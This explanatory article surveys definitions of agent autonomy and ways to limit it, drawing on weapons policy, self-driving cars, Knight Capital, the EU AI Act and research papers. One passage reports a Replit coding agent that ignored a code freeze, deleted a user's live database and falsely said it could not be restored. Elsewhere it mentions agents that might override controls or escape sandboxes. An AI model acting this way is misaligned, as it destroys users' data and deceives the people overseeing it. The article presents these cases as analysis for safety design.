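# When and how to limit the autonomy of artificial agents for safety

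## What do autonomy and organization mean for artificial agents?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Some agents only carry out steps that a person has approved. Others work unattended for long stretches, and some can generate goals of their own. Researchers call an agent's freedom from outside control its autonomy. They have debated the term's meaning since at least the early 1990s, first for robots and networks of cooperating programs and lately for agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Autonomy lets an agent deal with events its designers did not foresee, but it also makes the agent harder to predict, so designers in many fields restrict it to some degree. They can build limits into the agent, have a person supervise it, or place it in an organization with fixed roles and rules.

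### What counts as an agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as motors or grippers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on this definition and describes a typical current software agent, a language model that operates an ordinary computer. It perceives what is on the screen and acts by clicking, typing and running code. When a user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy, the agent can search the web, read reports, download data and write up an answer.

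*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) describes a hypothetical robot that fits tyres to cars on a production line. The robot must also keep its battery charged and avoid overheating.

### Four accounts of autonomy

Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, calls an agent autonomous when it has control over its internal state and its own behaviour. He contrasts agents with objects, the building blocks of many programs, which bundle data with the procedures that work on them. Any other code in the program can call an object's public procedures, and the object runs them. An agent instead receives a request, which it may carry out, refuse or negotiate. Jennings describes factories that work this way. Each part on the line and each machine has an agent, and the part's agent negotiates with the machines' agents for the operations it needs. If a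 machine breaks down, the part's agent can try another machine. Factories conventionally use a central schedule for the whole day, but they rarely keep to it because machines fail and jobs overrun.

Premm and Kirn (2017), in *Autonomous Agents in Multiagent Organizations*, object that Jennings does not specify when an agent has control over its own state and behaviour. The developer who wrote its code also has a large influence on both.

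Luck and d'Inverno define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In their scheme, an object is anything with features and possible actions, and it becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even somebody else's. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can generate goals. They give the tyre-fitting robot three motivations: achievement, "hunger" and self-preservation. Normally it generates the goal of attaching tyres, but it may replace that goal with recharging when its power runs low, and it can decide to pause when it is about to overheat. They argue that autonomy requires motivations because goals cannot pass from agent to agent forever, so the chain has to start with an agent that generates its own. Autonomy in this sense has no degrees.

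The engineers who chose the robot's motivations left its goals fairly open, although one could argue that those goals still come indirectly from outside. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, greed describes no particular state of the world, but it can generate the goal of robbing a bank.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for autonomy in cognitive agent architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), spell this out: an agent is autonomous from one party but perhaps not from another, for one goal but perhaps not for the next, and only in a given context. He also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which means having goals of one's own. The opposite of autonomy here is dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence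 Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, define it for two agents *i* and *j* and a task *τ*, at a given time and in a given context:

ObjDep(*i*, *j*, *τ*) = LoPow(*i*, *τ*) and Pow(*j*, *τ*)

Agent *i* depends on agent *j* for a task when *i* lacks the power to do it and *j* has that power, where power includes resources as well as skill. For example, a language-model agent without a password depends on its user to get into an account, but it can read a public web page without the user's help.

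Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, define an agent's autonomy as the degree to which its process of deciding how to pursue a goal is free from intervention by other agents. Others can interfere with an agent by changing its environment, influencing its beliefs, or taking part in deciding which subgoals it will pursue. No agent escapes every kind of interference, and Barber and Martin count only the last kind against its autonomy. They assess autonomy separately for each goal. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it does not autonomously choose the temperature. Slides from Barber's Laboratory for Intelligent Processes and Systems (2002) show a scale from 0, where the agent takes commands, to 1, where it decides alone or as the master of others, with consensus in the middle. Some systems use adjustable autonomy, which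 moves an agent along such a scale while it runs.

The accounts disagree about an agent that generates its own goal but needs help to achieve it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe hold in *Autonomy* that such an agent remains autonomous because it can still generate goals. Castelfranchi considers it dependent on the helper, at least for that goal. Under Barber and Martin's measure, the helper affects the agent's autonomy only if it takes part in deciding how the agent proceeds.

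Researchers disagree about whether an agent is autonomous if its user sets the goal and it works out the method itself. Luck and d'Inverno would say it is not. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, accept it as autonomous as long as it remains the main place where decisions are made. Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "autonomous", and Luck and colleagues concede that independence, which comes in degrees, is a workable approximation for practical purposes. But choosing goals and choosing means are separate freedoms, and a designer can grant one without the other.

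### A car that drives itself

Premm and Kirn doubt that a self-driving car should be called "autonomous". They suggest "fully automated" instead, since the developer supplies its rules and the passenger chooses its destination.

By Jennings's test, the car controls its steering, speed and braking, because the passenger does not command each of these individually. It does not control its destination. If it must accept any address, it is as obedient as a software object in that respect.

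In Luck and d'Inverno's scheme, the car is an agent but not an autonomous one, because its goal came from the passenger. A detour to a charging station would not make it autonomous if it charges only to reach the address, since charging is then a step towards the passenger's goal. The car would be autonomous if it had something like the tyre-fitting robot's "hunger" and could set the trip aside to satisfy it.

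Castelfranchi's approach requires listing whom an agent is autonomous from and about what. A self-driving car is autonomous from its passenger about when to change lanes, but not about where to go. It is not autonomous from the traffic authorities about speed, or from an ambulance that needs to pass. Barber and Martin would score the car's autonomy separately for each goal: close to 1 for reaching the address, somewhat less if the passenger also restricts the route, and 0 for choosing the address.

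The car therefore chooses its means but not its goals. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides without outside control, so a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies whose control the agent is free from and which decisions it can make. Goal autonomy, sometimes called self-motivation, is the freedom to choose or generate one's own goals. Premm and Kirn give the example of a taxi with more goal autonomy than the car, which aims to earn money and decides which customers to take. A fully autonomous agent would be free to choose both its goals and its means, and no one could restrict or override it. The taxi is not fully autonomous as long as its owner can recall it or the police can stop it.

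### Autonomy and capability

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it does sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

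To illustrate the separation, they keep the model, the tools and the question about generative AI the same and vary only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A user who is an operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. When the user is a consultant, the same agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look.

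Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, tie autonomy to capability instead. They consider every course of events that a robot's program can bring about within a time limit and call this set the robot's behaviour potential, BP. The courses of events that pass through a goal state make up its success potential, SP. The ratio between the sizes of the two sets shows how far the robot can manage without help:

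Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A thermostat whose only task is to keep a room at or below a given temperature scores a perfect 1 if its air conditioner is strong enough, but its behaviour potential is tiny.

This ratio is useful for finding out where a robot will need assistance. It doesn't show who may interrupt the robot, and even a machine that never fails could work under a supervisor with a stop button. Feng and colleagues' separation is more helpful for limiting an agent, because a designer can leave the agent's abilities intact and withdraw only its permission to use them unasked. Capability still affects how much permission is sensible, since an agent that often fails at a task is a poor candidate for doing it unsupervised.

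### Designed organizations

Premm and Kirn also imagine their self-driving car joining a convoy. Cars that travel close together meet less air resistance and take up less road, but each has to rely on the others to behave predictably. A car therefore gives up some control over its own driving while it is in the convoy.

A designed organization is a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and authority that a designer sets up for agents to work within. A convoy that kept the same structure from one trip to the next would be a simple example. Premm and Kirn emphasize that an organization lasts. It has long-term goals and needs stable structures, whereas a loose group of agents may form to solve one problem and then dissolve.

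A role is a position in the organization, with tasks, permissions and duties that stay the same whichever agent fills it. For example, if the front car sets the convoy's speed, a car that takes over at the front also takes over that duty. One agent may hold several roles, even in different organizations, and then has to resolve any conflict between their goals.

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. In the convoy, a following car must keep a certain distance and must not overtake. Jennings also counts rules about the roles themselves as norms, such as which agents may take on a role, under what conditions, and how to settle a conflict between two roles.

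Authority determines whose decision counts. Barber and Martin describe an organization's structure as specifying who decides how to pursue each goal and who may assign the resulting subtasks. An agent with authority over another can assign it a task without having to convince it that the task is worth doing.

Agents do not always follow their roles or the organization's rules. Jennings allows for deliberate violations, and Premm and Kirn point out that an organization cannot prevent an autonomous member from withdrawing when its own goals conflict with the common one. When agents do comply, the system becomes more predictable, but Jennings warns that rigid structures also take away some of the power that made agents attractive.

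An organization can remove several distinct freedoms, but joining one does not always reduce an agent's autonomy overall. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, argue that an organization can give an agent powers and resources, and so even increase its autonomy. The car in the convoy no longer sets its own distance, but with less drag it may be able to travel farther on its battery and reach places it otherwise couldn't.

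### Starting from the task or from the agents

A designer can begin with the whole task, divide it up and build agents to fit the pieces. Alternatively, a designer can begin with independent agents that have interests of their own and look for conditions under which they will cooperate. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, connect these approaches with two research traditions. Distributed problem solving starts from the task, and multi-agent systems research starts from the agents. (Today "multi-agent system" usually means any system of interacting agents. Durfee and Rosenschein use the older, narrower sense.)

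In distributed problem solving, designers program the agents themselves and can assume that the agents communicate truthfully and do what they promise. A classic example is the Contract Net, a procedure for sharing out work. An agent announces a task it wants to hand over, suitable agents reply with honest estimates of how well they could do it, and the best bidder gets the job, with no payment involved. Researchers judged such systems by their results. On a testbed in which scattered sensors tracked vehicles, they measured how long the network took to produce a correct map of the vehicles' movements, and whether it could still do so after losing messages or agents.

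Agents that are willing to work together can still do it badly. An important task may go unclaimed because the only suitable agent is busy with a job that others could have done. *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* (Durfee, 1999) therefore lists two requirements, coherence (the agents want to work together) and competence (they know how to).

Multi-agent systems research, in the narrow sense, assumes that each agent is rational and tries to maximize its own benefit, without assuming coherence. Researchers look for incentives and surroundings that lead such agents to behave well of their own accord, such as payment schemes that make telling the truth worthwhile.

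Lee and colleagues draw a similar contrast among language-model agents. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together perform different functions but exist only to serve the shared goal. An agent that trades for its own profit in a market can ignore or undermine what the market's operator wants.

There is no sharp boundary between the two approaches. Durfee and Rosenschein mention an open society of very different agents that all obey one legislator's laws, but do not say which kind of system it is. Watching the agents would not settle the question, because agents with a common goal also distract each other and act in conflicting ways.

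A designer's options for limiting agents depend on who built them. A designer who builds every agent can leave out goal autonomy and write restrictions into the code. If the system admits agents that other people built, the designer has to rely on conditions of entry, incentives and penalties, and must expect some of those agents to break the rules when they benefit from doing so.

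## Why is full autonomy unwanted in some domains?

Designers rarely want full autonomy for weapons, cars or trading programs, though their reasons vary. A fully autonomous agent might pursue goals that its principal, the person or body it acts for, never had. People around it might be unable to predict what it will do. It might cause harm too quickly for anyone to react, or harm that nobody can undo. There might also be nobody who can be held responsible for what it did. These worries are largely independent, since even a program that follows its instructions can lose a large amount of money in minutes.

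### Goals that depart from the principal's

A principal delegates a task to achieve its own goals, but an agent that chooses its goals may choose different ones. Luck and d'Inverno's robot, for example, stops fitting tyres because its battery is low. On a production line, this delays work by a few minutes. Withholding goal autonomy is therefore justified only in domains where even a rare departure from the principal's goals does more damage than the autonomy is worth. Weapons are a good example, because such a departure can kill people whom no commander meant to attack.

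The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. This includes some homing missiles, even though nobody steers them after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A weapon told to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator hasn't selected a specific group of tanks. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call off the attack.

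No such weapon has goal autonomy in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, because the commander supplies the goal and the weapon works out which objects to destroy. But the more it works out alone, the more room there is for a result the commander did not want. The directive's term for this is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

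The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do so when they plan a mission, without approving each shot. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

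The main exemption from the senior review lets the armed forces use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The department says it aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not to avoid all risk by never engaging a target.

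Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, also distinguishes between settings. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for the target. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a figure at a window might be hanging up laundry or preparing to fire. In 2009 he authorized his men to shoot after snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all pointed to the enemy. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome, but he wants software to inform the decision and a person to make it. His story is weak support for this, since human judgement failed. It better supports the directive's limits on time and area, which reduce the damage from a wrong choice whether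 a person or software makes it.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The department had 90 days, until 3 September, but it is unclear whether it has finished, and the requirements above are from the January 2023 version. The department must also review the directive every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes is the first fixed revision cycle since the original 2012 version. By law, the secretary of defense must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

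Some members of Congress worry that the rewrite will remove safeguards. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of more friendly fire and civilian harm. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident and get an ally to restrict US access to its bases or airspace. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorization bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

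In January, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment" (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). He also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

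Written limits also need people to apply them. NPR reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The guidelines, from a 2021 memo, are weaker than the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, a commander cannot correct a system that departs from its intended goal if nobody is monitoring it.

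### Behaviour that others can predict

The argument from predictability is that an agent working among others should give up options that they cannot anticipate, as the cars in Premm and Kirn's convoy do. For example, a driver pulls out of a side street because she expects the approaching car to keep to its lane and roughly to its speed. If that car were free to do anything its software judged best, she would have to wait for a much bigger gap, even if the software's choices were good.

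In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva explain that older autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed known rules. An agent built on a language model can pursue more complex objectives for longer, but it is less predictable because its workings are hard to inspect and the same input does not always lead to the same output.

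Car makers and regulators deal with the problem partly by restricting where and when a car may drive itself. The engineering association SAE International calls the permitted conditions an operational design domain, which covers geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. On SAE's scale, a Level 4 car needs no human driver inside its domain but does not drive itself outside it. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could.

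Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot shows how narrow a domain can be. The system drives on highways, but the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved it only for certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads.

Such a list mainly helps the manufacturer and the regulator, who can test the car to learn how it behaves in a limited range of situations. It is less useful to a pedestrian, who sees only the car. The list also describes the car's surroundings, and a car can behave unexpectedly in surroundings that a regulator has approved. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the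 crash as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is reasonable after most collisions, but nobody had anticipated one that left a person trapped under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

Restricting a car to approved conditions therefore reduces surprises but does not eliminate them. Traffic law prevents many of the rest, because it limits what the car may do within those conditions and other road users know the same rules.

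### Harm that is fast or hard to undo

Supervision protects people only if a supervisor can notice a mistake and intervene before it does damage. Some agents act too fast for that. Others work at an ordinary pace but take single steps that nobody can reverse. In either case an off switch is not enough, so something has to check the action before it takes effect.

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order. When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the setting still activated it on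 the eighth server.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was complete. But in 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter used to stop the function, so it kept sending orders without end. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

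The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

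The software at Knight could do harm because it was allowed to trade without anyone checking each order, even though it was not an AI system and had no goals of its own. Several such programs can also amplify each other's effects. SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which interactions between high-speed trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse in US share prices that cost about $1 trillion, although prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

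In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was building an application with a language-model coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then falsely reported that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

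Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones and offer a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Replit's changes are among the rules that block a harmful action outright.

The argument from speed and irreversibility is the easiest of the four to apply, because it concerns particular actions, such as sending an order or deleting a database. An agent can remain autonomous in everything else. The argument gives little reason to restrict an agent that works slowly on copies that someone can restore.

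### Someone who can answer for the agent

After the shooting in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. When people cause harm, others can demand an explanation from them, claim compensation or punish them. It is hard to see what any of this would achieve with software. A person therefore has to answer for what an agent does, and it seems unfair to blame someone who could neither understand the agent nor stop it. If both claims are right, someone must be able to oversee the agent, which full autonomy would make impossible.

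Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design what the Act calls high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps to run critical infrastructure. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

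Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

A person with a stop button may still be a weak safeguard, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. The article does not settle who pays for harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

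Answerability may not require oversight. A legal system can make owners pay for any harm their agents cause, whether or not the owners could have intervened, as many do with dangerous animals. That would provide compensation and give owners a reason to be careful. The argument therefore supports requiring an identifiable principal more strongly than it supports requiring constant supervision. It is strongest for decisions such as whom to shoot or whom to refuse a job, where people want an explanation from somebody who made the decision.

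### A case against building fully autonomous agents

The most general case against full autonomy is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. It argues that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. The paper divides agents into five levels according to how much the model decides what a program does and how much the developers fixed in advance.

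| Level | What the model does | Who controls what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | People control everything |
| 2. Router | Chooses between paths that developers wrote | People decide how functions work, the system decides when they run |
| 3. Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to it | People decide what functions do, the system decides how to run them |
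| 4. Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist, the system decides which to use, when and how |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system controls everything |

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research. They identified fourteen values that agents might promote or damage, and considered how increasing autonomy from level to level would affect each. Some problems exist at every level because they come from the underlying model. For example, a language model that gets facts wrong will do so even as a simple processor. But the consequences grow with autonomy, since an error can lead the agent to use the wrong tool at level 3 and can spread through a series of steps at level 4.

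In Mitchell and colleagues' analysis, safety, security and privacy all get worse as agents become more autonomous. The effect on other values is mixed. An agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful, and an accurate one can save more time. They nevertheless find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

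The case for drawing the line at level 5 is mostly about security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create security holes its developers did not foresee, and might override the controls people placed on it.

They also cite nuclear false alarms. In 1980, US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for keeping a human check on launch decisions, provided there is time for one. It is weaker evidence for requiring one on code-writing agents in general, since most of them do nothing comparable.

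Mitchell and colleagues argue from examples that risk rises with autonomy. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so their claim is plausible but has little data behind it. They acknowledge that some researchers want fully autonomous agents, either to understand human intelligence better or to compensate for human errors. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should still keep some control over such an intelligence if anyone builds it.

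### Have agents already reached the top level?

The answer depends on which of the paper's two definitions one uses. According to the table of levels, a fully autonomous agent creates and executes new code. Many agents in everyday use in late 2026 do this, including coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. The Replit agent that erased Lemkin's database would also qualify.

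However, Mitchell and colleagues define these agents in their introduction as able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Most coding agents are not supposed to do this. They typically ask for permission before running risky commands, or run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer that limits which files and networks they can reach. Some users switch these protections off to save time. The agent can then run any code it writes with the user's access rights, which comes close to meeting the stricter definition.

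Neither definition requires an agent to choose its own goals, and the example code for level 5 starts from a user's request. A coding agent that fixes a bug on request can therefore be at the top of the scale while having no goal autonomy, and its user can still shut it down. Agents deployed in late 2026 are well short of an agent that nobody can restrict or override. They generally have a lot of freedom in how they pursue their goals, but people set those goals and control the computers the agents run on.

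The recommendation "do not develop fully autonomous agents" is therefore ambiguous. Under the table's definition, it would prohibit a popular kind of product, including coding agents that work in a well-secured sandbox. It is easier to defend under the introduction's definition, where it would prohibit running agents without effective constraints.

### What an agent can reach

One objection to the scale is that risk depends on what an agent can access as well as on how autonomous it is. Knight Capital's software contained no model, so it would not be on the scale, but it lost hundreds of millions of dollars because it could trade on the firm's account. A level 5 agent in a sandbox with no network connection and no valuable files can do far less harm.

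Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this point. They give the example of an agent with access to its owner's bank account, which could make purchases but could also drain the account. The same model without that access could do neither. They think this risk increases with autonomy, because more autonomous agents tend to connect with more systems. But a designer can restrict an agent's access without greatly reducing its autonomy. Replit's decision to keep development and live databases apart reduces the damage its agent can do, while leaving it almost as free as before in how it writes an application.

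The scale can be defended on the grounds that code-writing agents can extend their own reach. Developers can list what an agent might do if it can only call three tools, but an agent that can write programs may find a password in a forgotten file and use it to get into a system that nobody meant to connect. Autonomy and reach are then no longer separate, and a restriction on reach is only as reliable as the sandbox that enforces it.

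The objection is a good argument against ranking agents by their level of autonomy alone. Still, if two agents have the same access and the same tendency to make mistakes, the one that acts without anyone's approval will usually be riskier. There are exceptions, because safety sometimes requires an agent to act without waiting for a person. In practice, a designer who is worried about a particular harm should first ask whether the agent needs access to the thing it could damage. Removing access that it doesn't need is easy, whereas asking a person to approve every step takes a lot of time.

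### Missing institutions

Virginia Dignum (2026), in *When “Agentic” Goes Rogue*, disputes that autonomy is the main problem. She was responding to a *Science* article about malicious swarms of AI agents that could manipulate public debate. Dignum agrees that such swarms are dangerous, but blames the currently popular practice of releasing large numbers of loosely constrained agents and expecting coordination to emerge by itself. She calls the result "agency without institutions".

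Her argument relies on decades of research on multi-agent systems. In her account, useful systems succeeded because explicit roles, norms, protocols and incentives structured their agents' autonomy. She compares this with traffic, which works because of lanes, signals and right-of-way rules, however intelligent the drivers are. She also cites Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Ostrom found that successful communities relied on rules, monitoring and sanctions, and avoided both complete central control and complete individual freedom.

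Dignum also objects to describing agents as though they acted on their own behalf. She argues that their apparent autonomy is power that designers and owners have delegated to them, and that talk of rogue agents hides who holds that power. This supports the argument about answerability, although she would focus more on the companies that deploy agents than on the person who can stop an agent.

The SIPRI essay gives her some support. It points out that AI companies mostly test their own agents individually, and that agents that behave well alone can still cause harm together. It proposes shared testing environments and a "social contract" of behavioural norms between agents. If the danger comes from agents interacting, as it did in the flash crash, lowering each agent's autonomy a little may not remove it.

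Dignum disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues less than it seems. She calls autonomy a design choice and wants people to decide how much of it agents have, where it applies and under which constraints. An agent that must follow traffic rules, for example, has less autonomy than one that doesn't have to. She differs from Mitchell and colleagues mainly in how she would limit autonomy, since she wants norms and accountability for the whole system rather than a ban on one kind of agent.

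Institutions can fail too. Knight Capital operated in one of the world's most heavily regulated markets, and the relevant rule was already in force, but the firm had no internal control that enforced it. Norms also do little to stop people who build agents to break them, as the makers of a malicious swarm would. Dignum's point is most persuasive for agents whose owners have something to lose from a sanction, and less so where owners are anonymous or the harm is over before anyone can impose a penalty.

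### Agents with moral status

These arguments all concern people's interests. If an agent had interests of its own that mattered morally, limiting its freedom might wrong the agent too. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza develop this possibility in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) and *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020).

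The earlier paper argues that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them, and that being made of silicon or having a designer is not such a difference. It then claims that there could be an artificial intelligence with no relevant difference from a human being, for instance in its psychology and social life. Such an AI would deserve similar moral consideration. This argument concerns only what is possible and does not imply that any existing agent deserves such consideration.

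In the later paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza apply the idea to design. They imagine a conscious space probe designed to want nothing more than to dive into the sun on a scientific mission that will destroy it. Although the probe is delighted to go, they think its makers did wrong by creating a being with human-like moral status that does not value its own life appropriately. They propose that designers give any such AI self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it.

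Human-like moral status in an agent would directly challenge the case for withholding goal autonomy. Designing such an agent to have no goals beyond its user's would resemble producing a willing servant, even though the same design is a safety feature in an ordinary agent. Mitchell and colleagues do not think current agents raise this issue. Philosophers usually explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, which AI agents are not known to have in that sense. Mitchell and colleagues therefore see no value in the agents' own agency that could offset the risks.

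Even if an agent had such a claim, it would not be a claim to full autonomy. Human adults choose many of their own goals, but police can stop them, courts can punish them and employers can dismiss them. An agent could therefore be treated like a human being and still be subject to most of the limits in this section, including a ban on deleting other people's databases. But the claim would count against designing the agent so that it could never want anything else, and against shutting it down merely for convenience.

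Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommend against creating AI whose moral status is unclear, because people would risk either mistreating a being that matters or making sacrifices for one that does not. A developer who follows this advice would avoid building agents that might have a claim to self-direction, and could then consider only safety when limiting the agents it does build. But there is no accepted test for consciousness, so the developer may not know which kind of agent it has built.

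## How can safety rules limit what a single agent does?

To stop an agent from causing a particular harm, a designer can build a rule into how the agent chooses its actions or place a check between the agent and its surroundings. In the early 1990s, researchers developed a version of the built-in rule for agents that plan by searching through possible sequences of actions. Language-model agents usually receive their rules as written instructions, which they can lose or ignore, so designers often add outside checks.

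### Two kinds of rule

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must obey people unless an order would lead to someone being harmed. It describes two agents that obey too literally. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

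Weld and Etzioni's agent is a planner. It has a description of the current state of the world and a list of what each action changes, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. They add two kinds of rule to this search, dont-disturb and restore.

The rule dont-disturb(*C*) forbids the agent to make the condition *C* false at any point. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world before the agent starts and *Wⱼ* the state after its *j*th action. A plan with *n* actions obeys the rule if the following holds for every *j* from 1 to *n* and for every instance of *C*, such as every file on a disk:

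If *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *Wⱼ*

The agent doesn't have to make *C* true if it was false at the start. Suppose *C* is that a user's files are private, and one of them is already public. The agent may leave that file public, but it must not expose any others. This definition ensures that dont-disturb rules never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. With ordinary constraints, no general procedure can determine whether a given set is consistent.

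The rule restore(*C*) is weaker. The agent may make *C* false while it works, as long as *C* is true again at the end:

If *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *Wₙ*, unless the goal requires *C* to be false

For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them for a message, and must compress them again afterwards.

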